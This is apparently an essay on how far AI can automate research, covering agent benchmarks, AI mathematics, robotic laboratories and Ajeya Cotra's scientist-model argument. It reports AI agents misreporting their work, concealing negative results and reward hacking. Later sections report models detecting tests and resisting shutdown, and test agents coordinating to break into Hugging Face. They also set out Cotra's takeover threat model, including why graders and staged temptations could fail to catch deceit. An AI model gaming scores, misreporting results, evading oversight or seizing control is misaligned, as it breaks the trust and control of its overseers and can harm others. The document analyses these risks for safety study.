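*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on a larger scale. It introduced AutoResearchEval, a set of 100 tasks drawn from published papers in seven scientific fields. Each task describes what scientists knew and what puzzled them, but withholds what they then found. Eight agents, each combining a model with supporting software, attempted every task, for a total of 800 runs. An AI judge checked each run's report, code, logs and data for 45 kinds of failure. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts on a sample of 50 runs.

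Engineering faults made up only 7.9% of the failures. Reports that did not match the work were far more common. In 72% of runs the agent described a method that its code did not carry out, and in 78% it claimed too much or concealed negative results. In the most common failure, which occurred in 82.5% of runs, the agent found a serious flaw while reviewing its own work, wrote it down, and reported the conclusion unchanged. Fei and colleagues have less confidence in this category because people find it harder to agree on such cases, so the exact figure may be off, but the finding fits what Kirgis and colleagues saw.

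One of their cases shows that an agent can diagnose a problem correctly and still respond to it wrongly. The agent's score was the average of its scores on six physics problems. It scored −12.1 on one of them, which dragged down the average, and it correctly wrote in its log that this was the problem to work on. After one failed attempt, it switched to a problem on which it was already beating the reference and raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79. Bringing the −12.1 about 3.5% closer to zero would have raised the average just as much.

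### Where the ideas come from

These tests gave the agents a question or a puzzle, but in a study reported by Times Higher Education, people chose only the broad themes, and 936 agents chose their own hypotheses and designs over 12 weeks. They produced 936 papers, mostly on language models and on how agents do research. In a blind comparison with recent papers by people, the researchers judged that 89% of the human papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. Without human direction, the agents clustered around small, freely available models and minor variations on existing tests.

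The agents' papers nevertheless scored higher for rigour and clarity. This is hard to reconcile with the failures that Fei and colleagues found, unless some of the scores reflect how rigorous the papers sounded. The study itself gives reason to suspect this. Some of its agents started a journal, where running a paper's code caught errors that AI reviewers had missed from the text alone.

*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, November 2026) locates the weakness more precisely. It divides each of 152 papers that ICLR chose for oral presentation into three tasks. In the first, the agent receives a general direction and the earlier papers that the work drew on, and proposes an idea. In the second, it receives the real idea and designs the experiments. In the third, it receives the idea, the plan and the findings, and writes the paper.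 A checklist scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the original it recovers.

The agents scored 0.65 for writing, 0.36 for experimental design and 0.29 for ideas, even when counting only their best idea for each paper. They identified the general problem much more often than the method. About 78% of their ideas combined pieces of the papers they had received. Si and colleagues examined 20 cases by hand and found that 17 of the agents' ideas did this, while none of the human ideas did.

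A low score here does not necessarily mean the idea was bad, because another team of good scientists might also have done something different with the same reading. The writing task was also easier, since it came with most of the content. Si and colleagues ran their main tests on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so that it could not have seen the papers in training. The model's tendency to recombine its sources is more informative than the low score, because it would explain why agents' papers so seldom contain anything new.

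### Mathematics and the price of a check

AI has got much further in mathematics, where a computer can do a large part of the checking. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a formal language, and a program then verifies every step. Anyone who leaves a gap has to mark it with the word "sorry". In August 2026 OpenAI released ten proofs of problems that had been open for at least ten years, and Quartz (2026) reports that they contained no "sorry". According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model produced the mathematical arguments, and people helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean.

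On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, after giving an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* puts the average computing used per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Many, but not all, of the proofs came with Lean versions.

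OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, because of a sign error in one that also affected the other two, and revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports, citing a company representative, that about half of the results were released without full verification. The three withdrawals out of 722 reflect only what OpenAI's own audit found in the first day, so they don't establish that the error rate is low. The results with complete Lean proofs are by far the most likely to be correct. A mathematician needs to read the others, and in the first days after the release no outside group had confirmed the collection as a whole.

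Lean can verify a valid proof of the wrong statement, so a person still has to check that the formal version matches the original question. A person also has to check that the result is new, which Lean can't show. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found solutions in existing papers. On the website that listed the problems, "open" meant only that the site's owner did not know of a solution.

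A correct proof may also be of little use. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among the October results. The colleague could not understand the paper and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away.

Even so, an unreliable system is more useful when its answers can be checked quickly. Suppose a system produces a correct proof once in twenty attempts, and each attempt takes three hours of computing. If a program can pick out the correct proof, each result takes about 60 hours of computing. If an expert needs a week to check each attempt, each result takes about 20 weeks of the expert's time, and the expert might have done better to work on the problem alone. A quick check also provides the score that Karnofsky's imaginary science game lacked,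 so developers can train a model on millions of attempts.

AI agents can produce research faster than people can read it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents worked on theoretical problems in five areas of optimisation and physical science. Within weeks they had produced a large body of notes, drafts and formal proofs, which the researchers estimate would take them months to review in full.

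A quick check can also mislead if it measures slightly the wrong thing. In one of Fei and colleagues' tasks, an agent was meant to learn from data how to solve a type of equation, and a program scored its answers. The agent noticed that the accompanying notes gave the exact solution, submitted it without looking at the training data, and got a nearly perfect score.

### Whether choosing the question comes last

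People often say that choosing what to study will be the last part of research that machines master. The study of 936 agents comes close to this view, predicting that better models will fix many of the coding errors but that original questions will still depend on people. The low scores for ideas in Si and colleagues' test suggest the same.

But Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents good questions, and the agents still failed. They could not design a convincing experiment or tell when to start again. Those steps have not been automated either, so nobody can yet say which will be last.

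AI systems already choose research questions in a weak sense. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave an agent a sentence or two on where to look, let it write and select its own questions, and reported all five final runs. Each run produced a complete paper, with no research advice from a person along the way. The reviewers, which were also AI models, rated the papers at or near workshop standard.

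Much of the judgement about which questions were worth asking came from Fujimura. In one of the 13 trial runs, Fujimura's instructions limited storage and computing time, and 7 of the agent's 15 candidate questions were about topics like compression and caching, apparently because it drew on its own working conditions. After Fujimura added a sentence suggesting societal problems, 14 of 15 candidates were about those. Other instructions also changed between the two runs, so the added sentence may not explain the whole shift. The final instructions also include a procedure of about 2,400 words for finding a good question, with a list of the kinds of study to avoid.

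The mathematical results do little to settle whether a model can think of interesting questions itself, because open problems are questions that mathematicians have already found interesting.

It is just as hard to establish whether a machine can decide what to do next. *Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turned such decisions into multiple-choice questions, such as whether to continue a line of research, modify it, branch off or abandon it. A small model trained for the purpose matched the answer key 89% of the time, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model without that training, matched it 36% of the time. But the answer key came from rules that the researchers had written, and the small model had trained on answers of the same kind. When another model answered 60 questions from an earlier version without seeing the key, it matched the key on only 15. The small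 model may have scored 89% mostly because it had learned the rules.

Machines generally do best at the steps that somebody can check quickly, such as making code run or completing a formal proof. If that pattern holds, choosing questions, designing experiments and knowing when to give up will be among the last steps to be automated. Some of the other failures look easier to repair. Fei and colleagues suggest that software could refuse to accept a report until the agent has dealt with the flaws it found itself. Such a rule would not help an agent that never thought of a second hypothesis, because its records would contain nothing to flag.

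The direct test of how well agents choose research questions would be to let them pick their own, publish the results, and see years later which results other scientists had used. By then the models would be long out of date.

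## Laboratory experiments without people

In most of science, somebody has to mix, heat or grow something to test an idea. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. To find a cheaper recipe for making a protein, for example, the software proposes a batch of recipes. A program translates each recipe into instructions for particular instruments, such as how many billionths of a litre of salt solution to drop into which well of a plastic plate. The robots run the experiment, and an instrument measures how much protein each well contains. The software uses these measurements to choose the next batch, and the loop repeats.

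Many laboratories already have robots that pipette all night from a list a scientist wrote. In a self-driving laboratory, the results change what the robots do next, without a scientist writing a new list.

### From Adam and Eve to yeast research at Chalmers

Ross King, now a professor at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, was the first to develop the idea of a general-purpose robot scientist, according to the university's announcement of his latest work (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*). He designed his first, Adam, to carry out experiments and generate new knowledge by itself, and his second, Eve, to discover drugs. The best-known autonomous laboratory for materials is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix powders, bake them and scan the products with X-rays. In 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that it had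 made dozens of new materials within days. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the count as 36 of 57 target materials. But outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and *Nature* later corrected the paper, according to Sisson (2026), *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*. Both objections concerned the interpretation of the results rather than the robots' handling of the powders.

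King's group has updated Eve with large language models and automated reasoning, software that draws logical conclusions from stored facts. The researchers supplied information about the genome and metabolism of brewer's yeast, along with the findings of earlier studies. The system uses this to identify questions about yeast, recommend experiments, evaluate the results and revise its next proposals. It does more of the research than the A-Lab's software did in 2023, when people supplied the list of targets. But yeast is a favourable subject, because it grows quickly and biologists have studied it thoroughly, which gives the software a lot to reason from. King and his colleague Ievgeniia Tiukova expect that, for now, such systems will take over routine cycles of forming and testing hypotheses. According to Wik, King says people are still essential for setting priorities and judging the broader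 meaning of findings.

### A cheaper protein

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory and asked it to make a fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible. They used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes protein with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells.

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) reports six rounds of experiments that tested 29,527 different recipes on 480 plates. Each plate held four copies each of 78 recipes, so that one badly filled well would not determine a recipe's result. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the previous record, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

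A program checked each design against the laboratory's limits before it reached the robots, and only two of the 480 plates had serious flaws. On one of them, a mistake in converting units left only two sugars in the wells.

GPT-5's contribution to the saving is harder to measure. People wrote all the robots' procedures, changed some of the stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them accurately, and bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. The largest improvement came in the fourth round. By then the team had improved the bacterial extract and the DNA that encodes the protein, and had given GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the record to beat. These changes came at about the same time, so nobody can separate their effects.

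GPT-5 also does not seem to have chosen the quantities of extract and DNA, which made up over 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe. The robots' standard procedure used less of both, and by the paper's figures this accounts for roughly four-fifths of the fall in cost per litre. GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that produced more protein from less extract, which was presumably the difficult part.

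Michael Jewett, whose laboratory at Stanford set the earlier record, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. But the result may not transfer easily to other proteins or equipment. The $422 figure comes from small tubes that people tested by hand. In the robots' much smaller wells, the same recipe produced about a tenth as much protein, probably because the mixture got less oxygen. When the team tried another of its best recipes on twelve other proteins, only six appeared clearly in a standard test.

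### What is hard to mechanise

Translating a plan into instructions for laboratory instruments used to take a specialist, because instruments differ in what they can do and which commands they accept. Several groups now use agents for this. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States has an agent that turns a scientist's plan into files for a robot called Big Kahuna (PNNL, 2026). Jiang (2026) tested another agent, ProtoPilot, on 294 tasks based on 98 trusted biology protocols, because a protocol can read well and still include steps the device cannot perform.

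The most elaborate example is AutoDNA, which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. One of its agents plans the experiment, another reads the literature, and others keep track of chemicals, write code and run the machines. An earlier version of the paper, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), explains how the system turns a plan into instructions for the machines. An agent reads each instrument's manual and reduces the instrument's operation to a few basic commands. A thermal cycler, which heats and cools tubes, needs only two, one to set the temperature and one to start. Without descriptions of these commands, the code-writing agent produced only an outline that no machine could run.

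The agent used them to write working code for a test that detects particular genetic sequences. The code included a command to close the tubes before heating them, although the plan had not mentioned lids. Technicians do many such things without being told, and protocols often leave them out, which is one reason laboratory skill is hard to write down. The agent also detected that it had left out the transfer of a chemical. Without that step, the machines would have heated and measured empty wells.

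AutoDNA's main demonstration was storing data in DNA and reading it back. In the 2025 version, it encoded a 46-byte quotation from Stephen Hawking in 78 short DNA strands, built the strands, read them and recovered the text. This took 162.9 hours, 25 instruments and 9,365 steps. According to Nakamura (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, the version in *Nature* used more than 20 kinds of instrument and 11,382 operations, and recovered its data without error. People still restocked chemicals and other supplies and maintained the machines. Wu and colleagues cite another group's automated DNA storage from 2019, so the main advance is that agents now write the procedures and coordinate the instruments.

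AutoDNA also improved its own method of building DNA. Over five rounds, changes to the washing liquid and the amounts of the ingredients raised the success rate for adding each letter from 93% to about 98%, similar to the best results people had reached by hand. The most common remaining error was a missing letter, which Wu and colleagues blame mainly on tiny magnetic beads sticking together. Better planning alone would not stop this clumping, which they hope to fix later.

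Faults are a problem even in a well-designed laboratory. At the A-Lab, a jammed rack or a spilled sample can stop the robots in the middle of the night. A graduate student gets an alert, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed. Sisson reports that, early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

*Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists faults that are harder to notice than a jammed machine, including contamination, mixed-up samples and conditions that drift over time. If a sensor slowly goes wrong, the software will treat its false readings as discoveries and design the next round of experiments around them. An experienced technician might notice that a liquid was the wrong colour, but a robot would miss this unless someone had equipped it to measure colour.

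In a TechCrunch interview retold by IT之家, Piotr Byrski, chief executive of the chemistry company Molecule.one, said that laboratories are designed around people, so automating one part tends to create a new bottleneck next to it. His company therefore built its laboratory together with the AI that runs it.

### A month of chemistry with Gemini and Maria

In October 2026 Google and Molecule.one tested whether AI could also supply the research idea. They combined Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, with Maria, Molecule.one's system for planning chemistry experiments and running them in its robotic laboratory. The dates and the details of human intervention come from IT之家 and UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, which both draw on TechCrunch's report.

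| When | What Gemini and Maria did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 October | Chose a research idea and wrote a detailed plan | Asked for valuable new reagents and a reaction that works in a single container |
| 12 October | Planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes | Adjusted the plan |
| From 14 October | Ran the experiments and, six days later, finished analysing the data | Examined the products and found out why the reaction had failed |
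| By 1 November | Planned and ran 96 more experiments, of which 37 worked, then seven in a single container, of which six worked | Ran some confirming experiments themselves, then asked for a round without the problem ingredient |

The team wanted to remove one nitrogen atom from the middle of a molecule so that a carbon-carbon bond joins two common building blocks. Many drugs contain such structures. Chemists call such precise changes skeletal editing, and the team described it as a "holy grail" of organic chemistry. Running all the steps in one container is cheaper because nobody has to purify the product between them.

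The first round failed almost completely. Some promising intermediate products formed, but the nitrogen did not move. Chemists found that two ingredients present in nearly all of the 384 experiments reacted badly with each other, which neither the people nor the AI had predicted. One experiment without that combination worked, and the second round built on it.

Running hundreds of experiments at once is much less useful if they share a flaw. A quick test of those two ingredients together might have saved most of the first round. The most important human contribution was the diagnosis. This fits what Kirgis and colleagues found in computer-based research, where agents coped with the engineering but responded badly when an approach failed.

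A shortage of robot time does not explain why the project took a month. Molecule.one's *Research Partnerships* gives the laboratory's capacity as 12,000 very small experiments a week, and the three rounds totaled 487. Some of the month went to chemistry that could not be hurried, and some to people checking plans and products. The AI planned the 384 experiments in 30 minutes, so planning them in 30 seconds would barely have shortened the project.

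By 1 November the reaction worked with a wide range of starting compounds, and the team posted its results as a preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed. The researchers are not ready to leave the whole job to AI, which had misread some of the papers it cited and missed the incompatible ingredients. They think more computing could fix some of these faults.

People did a similar share of the work in an earlier project at the same laboratory. In June, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4 and Maria had improved a reaction that medicinal chemists use but often struggle with. GPT-5.4 chose the reaction and proposed that a mild oxidant would help. Maria ran 10,080 reactions, and the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* says that people wrote the prompts, made minor corrections to the procedures, approved the experiments and wrote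 the paper. They also repeated the reaction by hand for 14 pairs of compounds, and 11 gave higher yields, which makes the result more convincing than robot data alone.

### How long physical tests take

Robots do not make cells grow faster. Smith and colleagues had to grow bacteria overnight to start the culture from which they made their extract, and most of their plates then sat at 30°C for 20 hours.

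Running 29,527 tests of 20 hours each one at a time would take about 67 years. If all the plates in a round sit in incubators together, each round needs only one 20-hour wait, and six rounds need five days. The project took six months, so most of the time went to other things. Some of these, such as preparing chemicals and waiting for a free machine, could take much less time. AI that made better use of each round might also need fewer rounds.

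The minimum time for a project is roughly the number of sequential rounds of experiments multiplied by the length of a round. Robots can fit more experiments into each round, and choosing experiments well can reduce the number of rounds. According to Sisson, the A-Lab, which works mostly with powders and ovens, goes through its loop about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But testing whether a battery will last ten years requires aging it or finding a faster test that predicts how it will age.

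Each round of testing on animals or people takes much longer. The standard test for whether a chemical causes cancer in rats exposes them to it for about two years, most of a rat's life. A trial that measures whether cancer patients survive for five years takes at least that long, plus the time needed to recruit them. Trials also depend on earlier trials, since doctors need to know which doses are safe before they give a drug to thousands of people. A million extra AI researchers could propose more drugs, but they could not shorten the five years needed to measure survival.

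Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that in medicine, unlike in mathematics, each test is slow and expensive and may settle only part of the question. AI therefore has far fewer results to learn from, and each may take months.

Large instruments and factories add another delay because they must be built before the research can begin. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and first sent a beam around it in 2008. AI might shorten the design work, but the tunnels, magnets and concrete structures would still have to be built. Machines that could build them faster would need very different abilities from those of a robot arm that moves plates around a laboratory.

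Testing many things together can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If exactly one of 1,024 molecules kills a bacterium, finding it by testing each molecule separately could take over a thousand tests, but ten mixtures are enough. Researchers number the molecules from 0 to 1,023 and write each number in binary, as ten digits that are each 0 or 1. The first mixture contains every molecule whose first digit is 1, the second contains every molecule whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each digit of the right molecule's number is 1 if the corresponding mixture kills the bacterium and 0 if it doesn't. All ten tests can run on the same day.

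*Information-Dense Synthesis for Molecular Discovery* (Jakobsen and Weinstein, 2026) proposes a more sophisticated version, in which an algorithm controls how chemists make the mixtures so that each test reveals as much as possible. In theory, the number of tests then grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, as in the example, or in some cases does not grow at all. In simulations based on protein data, the method found active molecules with about a tenth as many experiments as existing methods. It may do worse with real mixtures, since their ingredients can interfere with one another, as they did in Molecule.one's first round.

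Simulation can also remove the need for some tests. AlphaFold's predictions already spare biologists some of the work of measuring protein shapes. If computer screening cut a search from ten rounds of tests to three, and each round took a month, it would save seven months. A simulation could replace a drug's final trial only if doctors trusted it to predict what happens in patients. To earn that trust, its makers would have to compare its predictions with the results of many real trials, which would take years.

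## The scientist model, a single system able to do any research job

Under Karnofsky's definition, PASTA can be one system or many. Ajeya Cotra examined the case of one system in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), a post on Cold Takes. A fictional company, Magma, trains Alex, which Cotra calls a "scientist model", to do everything a scientist or engineer does at a computer, from looking things up and writing code to holding calls with collaborators. Magma then runs many copies of Alex to work on chips, biotechnology, robots and AI itself. Cotra argues that unless Magma takes special precautions, the copies will probably seize control from people.

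### How Magma trains Alex

For simplicity, Cotra has Alex repeatedly receive a picture of a computer screen and respond with a keystroke. An untrained network would type nonsense, so Magma first trains Alex to predict what comes next in large collections of text and video. A model can get good at predicting wedding announcements by memorising them, but to predict every kind of writing it has to learn more general things, such as how causes lead to effects and how people tend to behave. Magma then trains Alex to imitate people by showing it what someone saw on a screen and adjusting it towards what that person did. After this, Alex uses a computer roughly as a person would.

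The rest of Alex's training is reinforcement learning. In each episode, Alex attempts a task and receives rewards during it or at the end. Training adjusts the network to increase the total reward in each episode, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The tasks range from olympiad mathematics and strategy games to writing software and giving business advice. People judge much of the work but rely on automatic scores for some of it, as a manager might judge a salesperson mostly by sales. Cotra calls the whole method "human feedback on diverse tasks".

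Companies had already used all of these techniques on leading models by 2022. Magma would need harder and more varied tasks, a bigger network and a lot of human labour, but Cotra thought it might not need to invent anything fundamentally new.

She thought the scenario was very unlikely to happen in exactly this form. She expected slower progress and more division of labour between models. She also expected companies to train each generation on the experience of models already in use, which would blur the line between the laboratory and the outside world. She put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at at least a little over 5%, and thought that the sooner it came, the more its development would resemble Alex's.

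The scenario is useful because it is specific enough to debate. Some machine-learning researchers had told Cotra that they thought this route was much more likely than she did, but also much less dangerous. The scenario also deliberately leaves out most precautions so readers can see what those precautions would have to prevent.

### One model or many services

PASTA could instead take the form of Comprehensive AI Services, a proposal by the researcher Eric Drexler in which many models, each built and trained for a particular kind of work, together do what Alex does alone. For a new drug, one service might search the literature, another propose molecules and a third plan how to make them. As Cotra describes the idea, the collection can plan across many fields although no single model plans well outside its own. If that worked, the service that proposed molecules could not plot against its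 owners, because it would have little ability outside that task.

The research systems of 2026 look like Drexler's services from the outside because they break research into stages. Examples include the laboratory systems in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British funding agency ARIA, and the paper-writing pipeline in the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026).

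But the models that handle the individual stages are mostly generalists. The three commercial models in the quantum-spin project, for example, could each do many tasks unrelated to physics, such as writing a business plan. Specialists such as AlphaFold and Molecule.one's Maria tend to work alongside a general model that does the broader planning. The ability to plan broadly is therefore inside the components, as in Cotra's account, whereas Drexler's design would keep it out of them.

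Companies are developing these models in a way that is closer to Cotra's main forecast than to Alex's story. They release new models every few months, and they had widely deployed earlier ones before any could run a good research project alone.

### Why Alex might seize control

Cotra argues that a takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, Magma's training method is enough to automate research, and Magma takes only basic safety measures. She thinks the assumption about training is plausible, but she does not claim that the other two are true.

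One objection to the racing assumption is that companies would stop once their models became dangerous, as many safety researchers hoped. Cotra replies that if enormously powerful AI is possible, somebody will race to build it, perhaps an authoritarian government, and everyone else will feel some pressure to get there first. OpenAI's temporary pauses in 2026 are evidence against the strict form of the assumption, but they don't show that others would stop racing.

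Readers of the post were more doubtful that the training would work. One machine-learning researcher put the chance that this method would produce PASTA at about zero. PASTA has to judge whether ideas are good and come up with new ones. On such tasks, people give poor feedback, rewards are rare and an episode can last for years, whereas human feedback had worked best on short tasks with frequent, accurate rewards. The researcher expected the method to produce a useful research assistant that could never complete the whole research loop. Karnofsky's imaginary science game had the same problem.

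Other readers replied that much the same objection could have been made about language models in 2017, and would have been wrong about many tasks. They also pointed out that in mathematics a proof is much easier to check than to find. The sceptic answered, reasonably, that an argument like this would rule out ever needing a breakthrough. So far, the objection has been more useful for predicting which abilities arrive last than for justifying a probability of zero. Models have produced proofs of open problems, but Kirgis and colleagues' agents still failed to design convincing experiments and to recognise when to start again.

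Cotra knew that AI companies employ people to work on exactly this danger, but she expected the least cautious companies to set the pace in a race, which would make her assumption about safety true in effect. "Basic" also covers more than one might think. In the *Appendices* to the post, she goes through several measures that sound sensible and explains why she thinks each would fall short.

| What Magma tries | Why deceit could still pay |
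|---|---|
| Better-informed people to grade the work | Even the best graders have blind spots |
| Instructions to act as a very wise and ethical person would | Alex could act as ordinary people imagine such a person would |
| A demand for proof or justification | This works well in mathematics, but in economics or policy a persuasive argument can be wrong |
| More varied training tasks | Alex would get more practice at working out what each grader rewards |
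| Staged temptations, with a penalty for giving in | Alex could learn to guess which temptations are staged |

She thinks these measures would help, and would probably stop the model from making prejudiced remarks or carelessly deleting a customer's files. But she thinks this makes the danger worse in one way, because a company that had fixed every fault it could see would feel it was acting responsibly by releasing the model.

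Alex also needs to plan well. The main reason to doubt that automating research requires any single model to do this is Drexler's proposal that many specialized AI services could do the work together. Cotra answers that Magma would deliberately train Alex to plan, because much of a scientist's value lies in finding unexpected ways around problems.

The argument also depends on Alex understanding how Magma trains it, which even a good planner might not. Cotra imagines a scale of such understanding that runs from video game characters, which have none, through mice, dogs and schoolchildren to a law associate who knows that drinking with the partners affects promotion. She placed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, low on the scale. She thinks Magma could not simply keep Alex ignorant, because the clues would be everywhere and because an AI that knew nothing about machine learning could not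 do research in the field.

### Reward for appearing good

Human graders reward what looks good to them, which is usually but not always what is good. Cotra imagines that the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s. If Alex had worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would have earned more reward by keeping quiet. Magma's graders presumably have mistaken beliefs too. A model that understood this would earn the most reward by being honest when graders rewarded honesty and misleading them when they did not. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

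Several readers thought Cotra exaggerated the pressure. They argued that graders hardly ever reward a model for hurting people or making them unhappy, so Alex might learn to help people long before it understood its training and have little reason to change afterwards. Cotra answered that in nearly every complicated task, a little flattery or a hidden flaw would raise the score, so the pressure would be slight but constant.

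Another reader asked why a model trained with rewards should come to value reward at all. Cotra replied that her claim was about behaviour, and that training would favour models that worked out how to get the most reward, whatever they valued. The reader was not persuaded, and argued that being shaped by rewards does not make a creature pursue them, since some neuroscientists know they could get more reward by stimulating their brains directly but don't do it. The objection has some force, because reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model tries, so it could not strengthen deception in a model that never tried to deceive its graders. Over millions of attempts, though, it would be surprising if no model ever tried.

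### What changes at deployment

In the laboratory, this leads to nothing worse than some flattery and concealment. Then Magma puts hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies to work. They read and write much faster than people, and some of their research lets Magma run even more copies. Before long, Magma's staff are like someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of the next three centuries. They can no longer judge individual decisions, so they reward the copies for rough signs of success, such as rising profits.

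Cotra argues that a model that had learned to maximise reward would now do best by taking control of whatever decides its reward. A model with some other aim would do better without people who could retrain it or switch it off. If Magma caught an early attempt and penalised it, the training might mainly teach the model to wait until it was sure of success.

Cotra grants that the model might have learned to help people. But during training it would have behaved just like a model that pursued only reward, or one with some stranger aim, because any other behaviour would have scored lower. Magma's records would look the same in every case, so they would give no particular reason to expect the helpful model.

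This is the least secure part of the argument. The records fit many aims, but those aims need not be equally likely, and people reward helpfulness from the beginning. Training also counts only the reward within an episode, and a model that cared only about its current task would gain little from a conspiracy lasting months. Cotra acknowledges that "maximising reward" is ambiguous, but thinks that on most readings a sufficiently powerful model would gain by taking control.

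### What has happened since

Cotra predicted that evidence would not settle the matter, because both sides could interpret it as support for their view. If researchers train a fault out of a model and it does not return, an optimist will say the method works, and a pessimist will say the model has learned what the tests check for.

She described results that would change her mind. Researchers would show that a model can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and then correctly predict that it would approach purple ones instead. If they could do this many times, in different fields, they would understand how training falls short of producing the behaviour it rewards most. This is a severe demand to make of the optimists, and one could equally ask the pessimists to predict particular acts of deceit.

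Some of the behaviour Cotra described has since appeared. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of models that flatter their users, that detect tests and adjust their behaviour, and that resist shutdown when their instructions are incomplete. GPT-3 could not reliably describe its own training, so models have since moved up Cotra's scale.

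A good test result is less reassuring if the model can recognise tests, though recognising a test doesn't mean the model is plotting. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it recognises as tests and 10% of all others, and that it recognises 80% of tests. Testers will measure a rate of 2.8%, less than a third of the rate in ordinary tasks. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are difficult to obtain because testers can't easily measure how a model behaves when it detects no sign of a test.

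Models have also been caught pursuing a score instead of the purpose behind it, which researchers call reward hacking. One example is the agent in Fei and colleagues' tests that submitted a ready-made solution from its notes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) mentions a leading developer's report of a model that tried and failed to interfere with its own reward. Such cases support the claim that models can learn the wrong lesson from a score, but they do not show that a model has any plan extending beyond the task. Cotra herself wrote in 2022 that the known examples were mostly harmless and easy to correct.

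The most serious evidence comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Bengio writes more generally about the year's incidents in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, saying that agents cheated on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them.

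This fits Cotra's argument closely in one respect, because the agents went to great lengths, and did real harm, over something connected with their score. It also happened during a test, so the separation between the laboratory and the outside world, which Cotra assumed for simplicity, was weaker than in her story. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

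But the incident was not an attempt to take over anything larger. The agents were being tested on hacking, so breaking into computers was close to what OpenAI had asked them to do. About 500 of them did not take part, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that copies act as one. The agents that did take part also did not wait until people would be unable to respond, as a patient schemer would. METR inferred the agents' motives from what they wrote and did, and an agent's written reasoning may not fully explain why it acts.

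The incident therefore makes the middle of Cotra's argument, where models pursue reward against their makers' wishes, more believable. The last step, from pursuing reward to a takeover, still depends mostly on reasoning.

### Whether hard science requires goals

All of this would matter less if an AI could do science without pursuing goals. Barnett and Gillen (2024) argue in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* that it could not. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but the views are their own.

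They have in mind projects on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. An AI counts if it at least makes people dramatically faster at this work. They reckon that an AI that made people thirty times faster would be doing 97% of the work and could very likely do effectively all of it.

Nobody can write down the steps for curing cancer in advance, so people can only describe the result they want. The obstacles are also unpredictable. If a project has 20 stages and each could go wrong in ten ways, there are 10²⁰ combinations of problems, far too many to prepare for one by one. It takes much less work to keep the desired result in mind and find a way around each problem when it appears. An AI that does this reliably will behave as though it is pursuing the result.

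Barnett and Gillen put the idea in mathematical form. Let a be the AI's early actions, s the state of the world some time later, and g whether the AI has achieved its goal. They call a goal "consequentialist" if

I(a; g | s) ≤ ε

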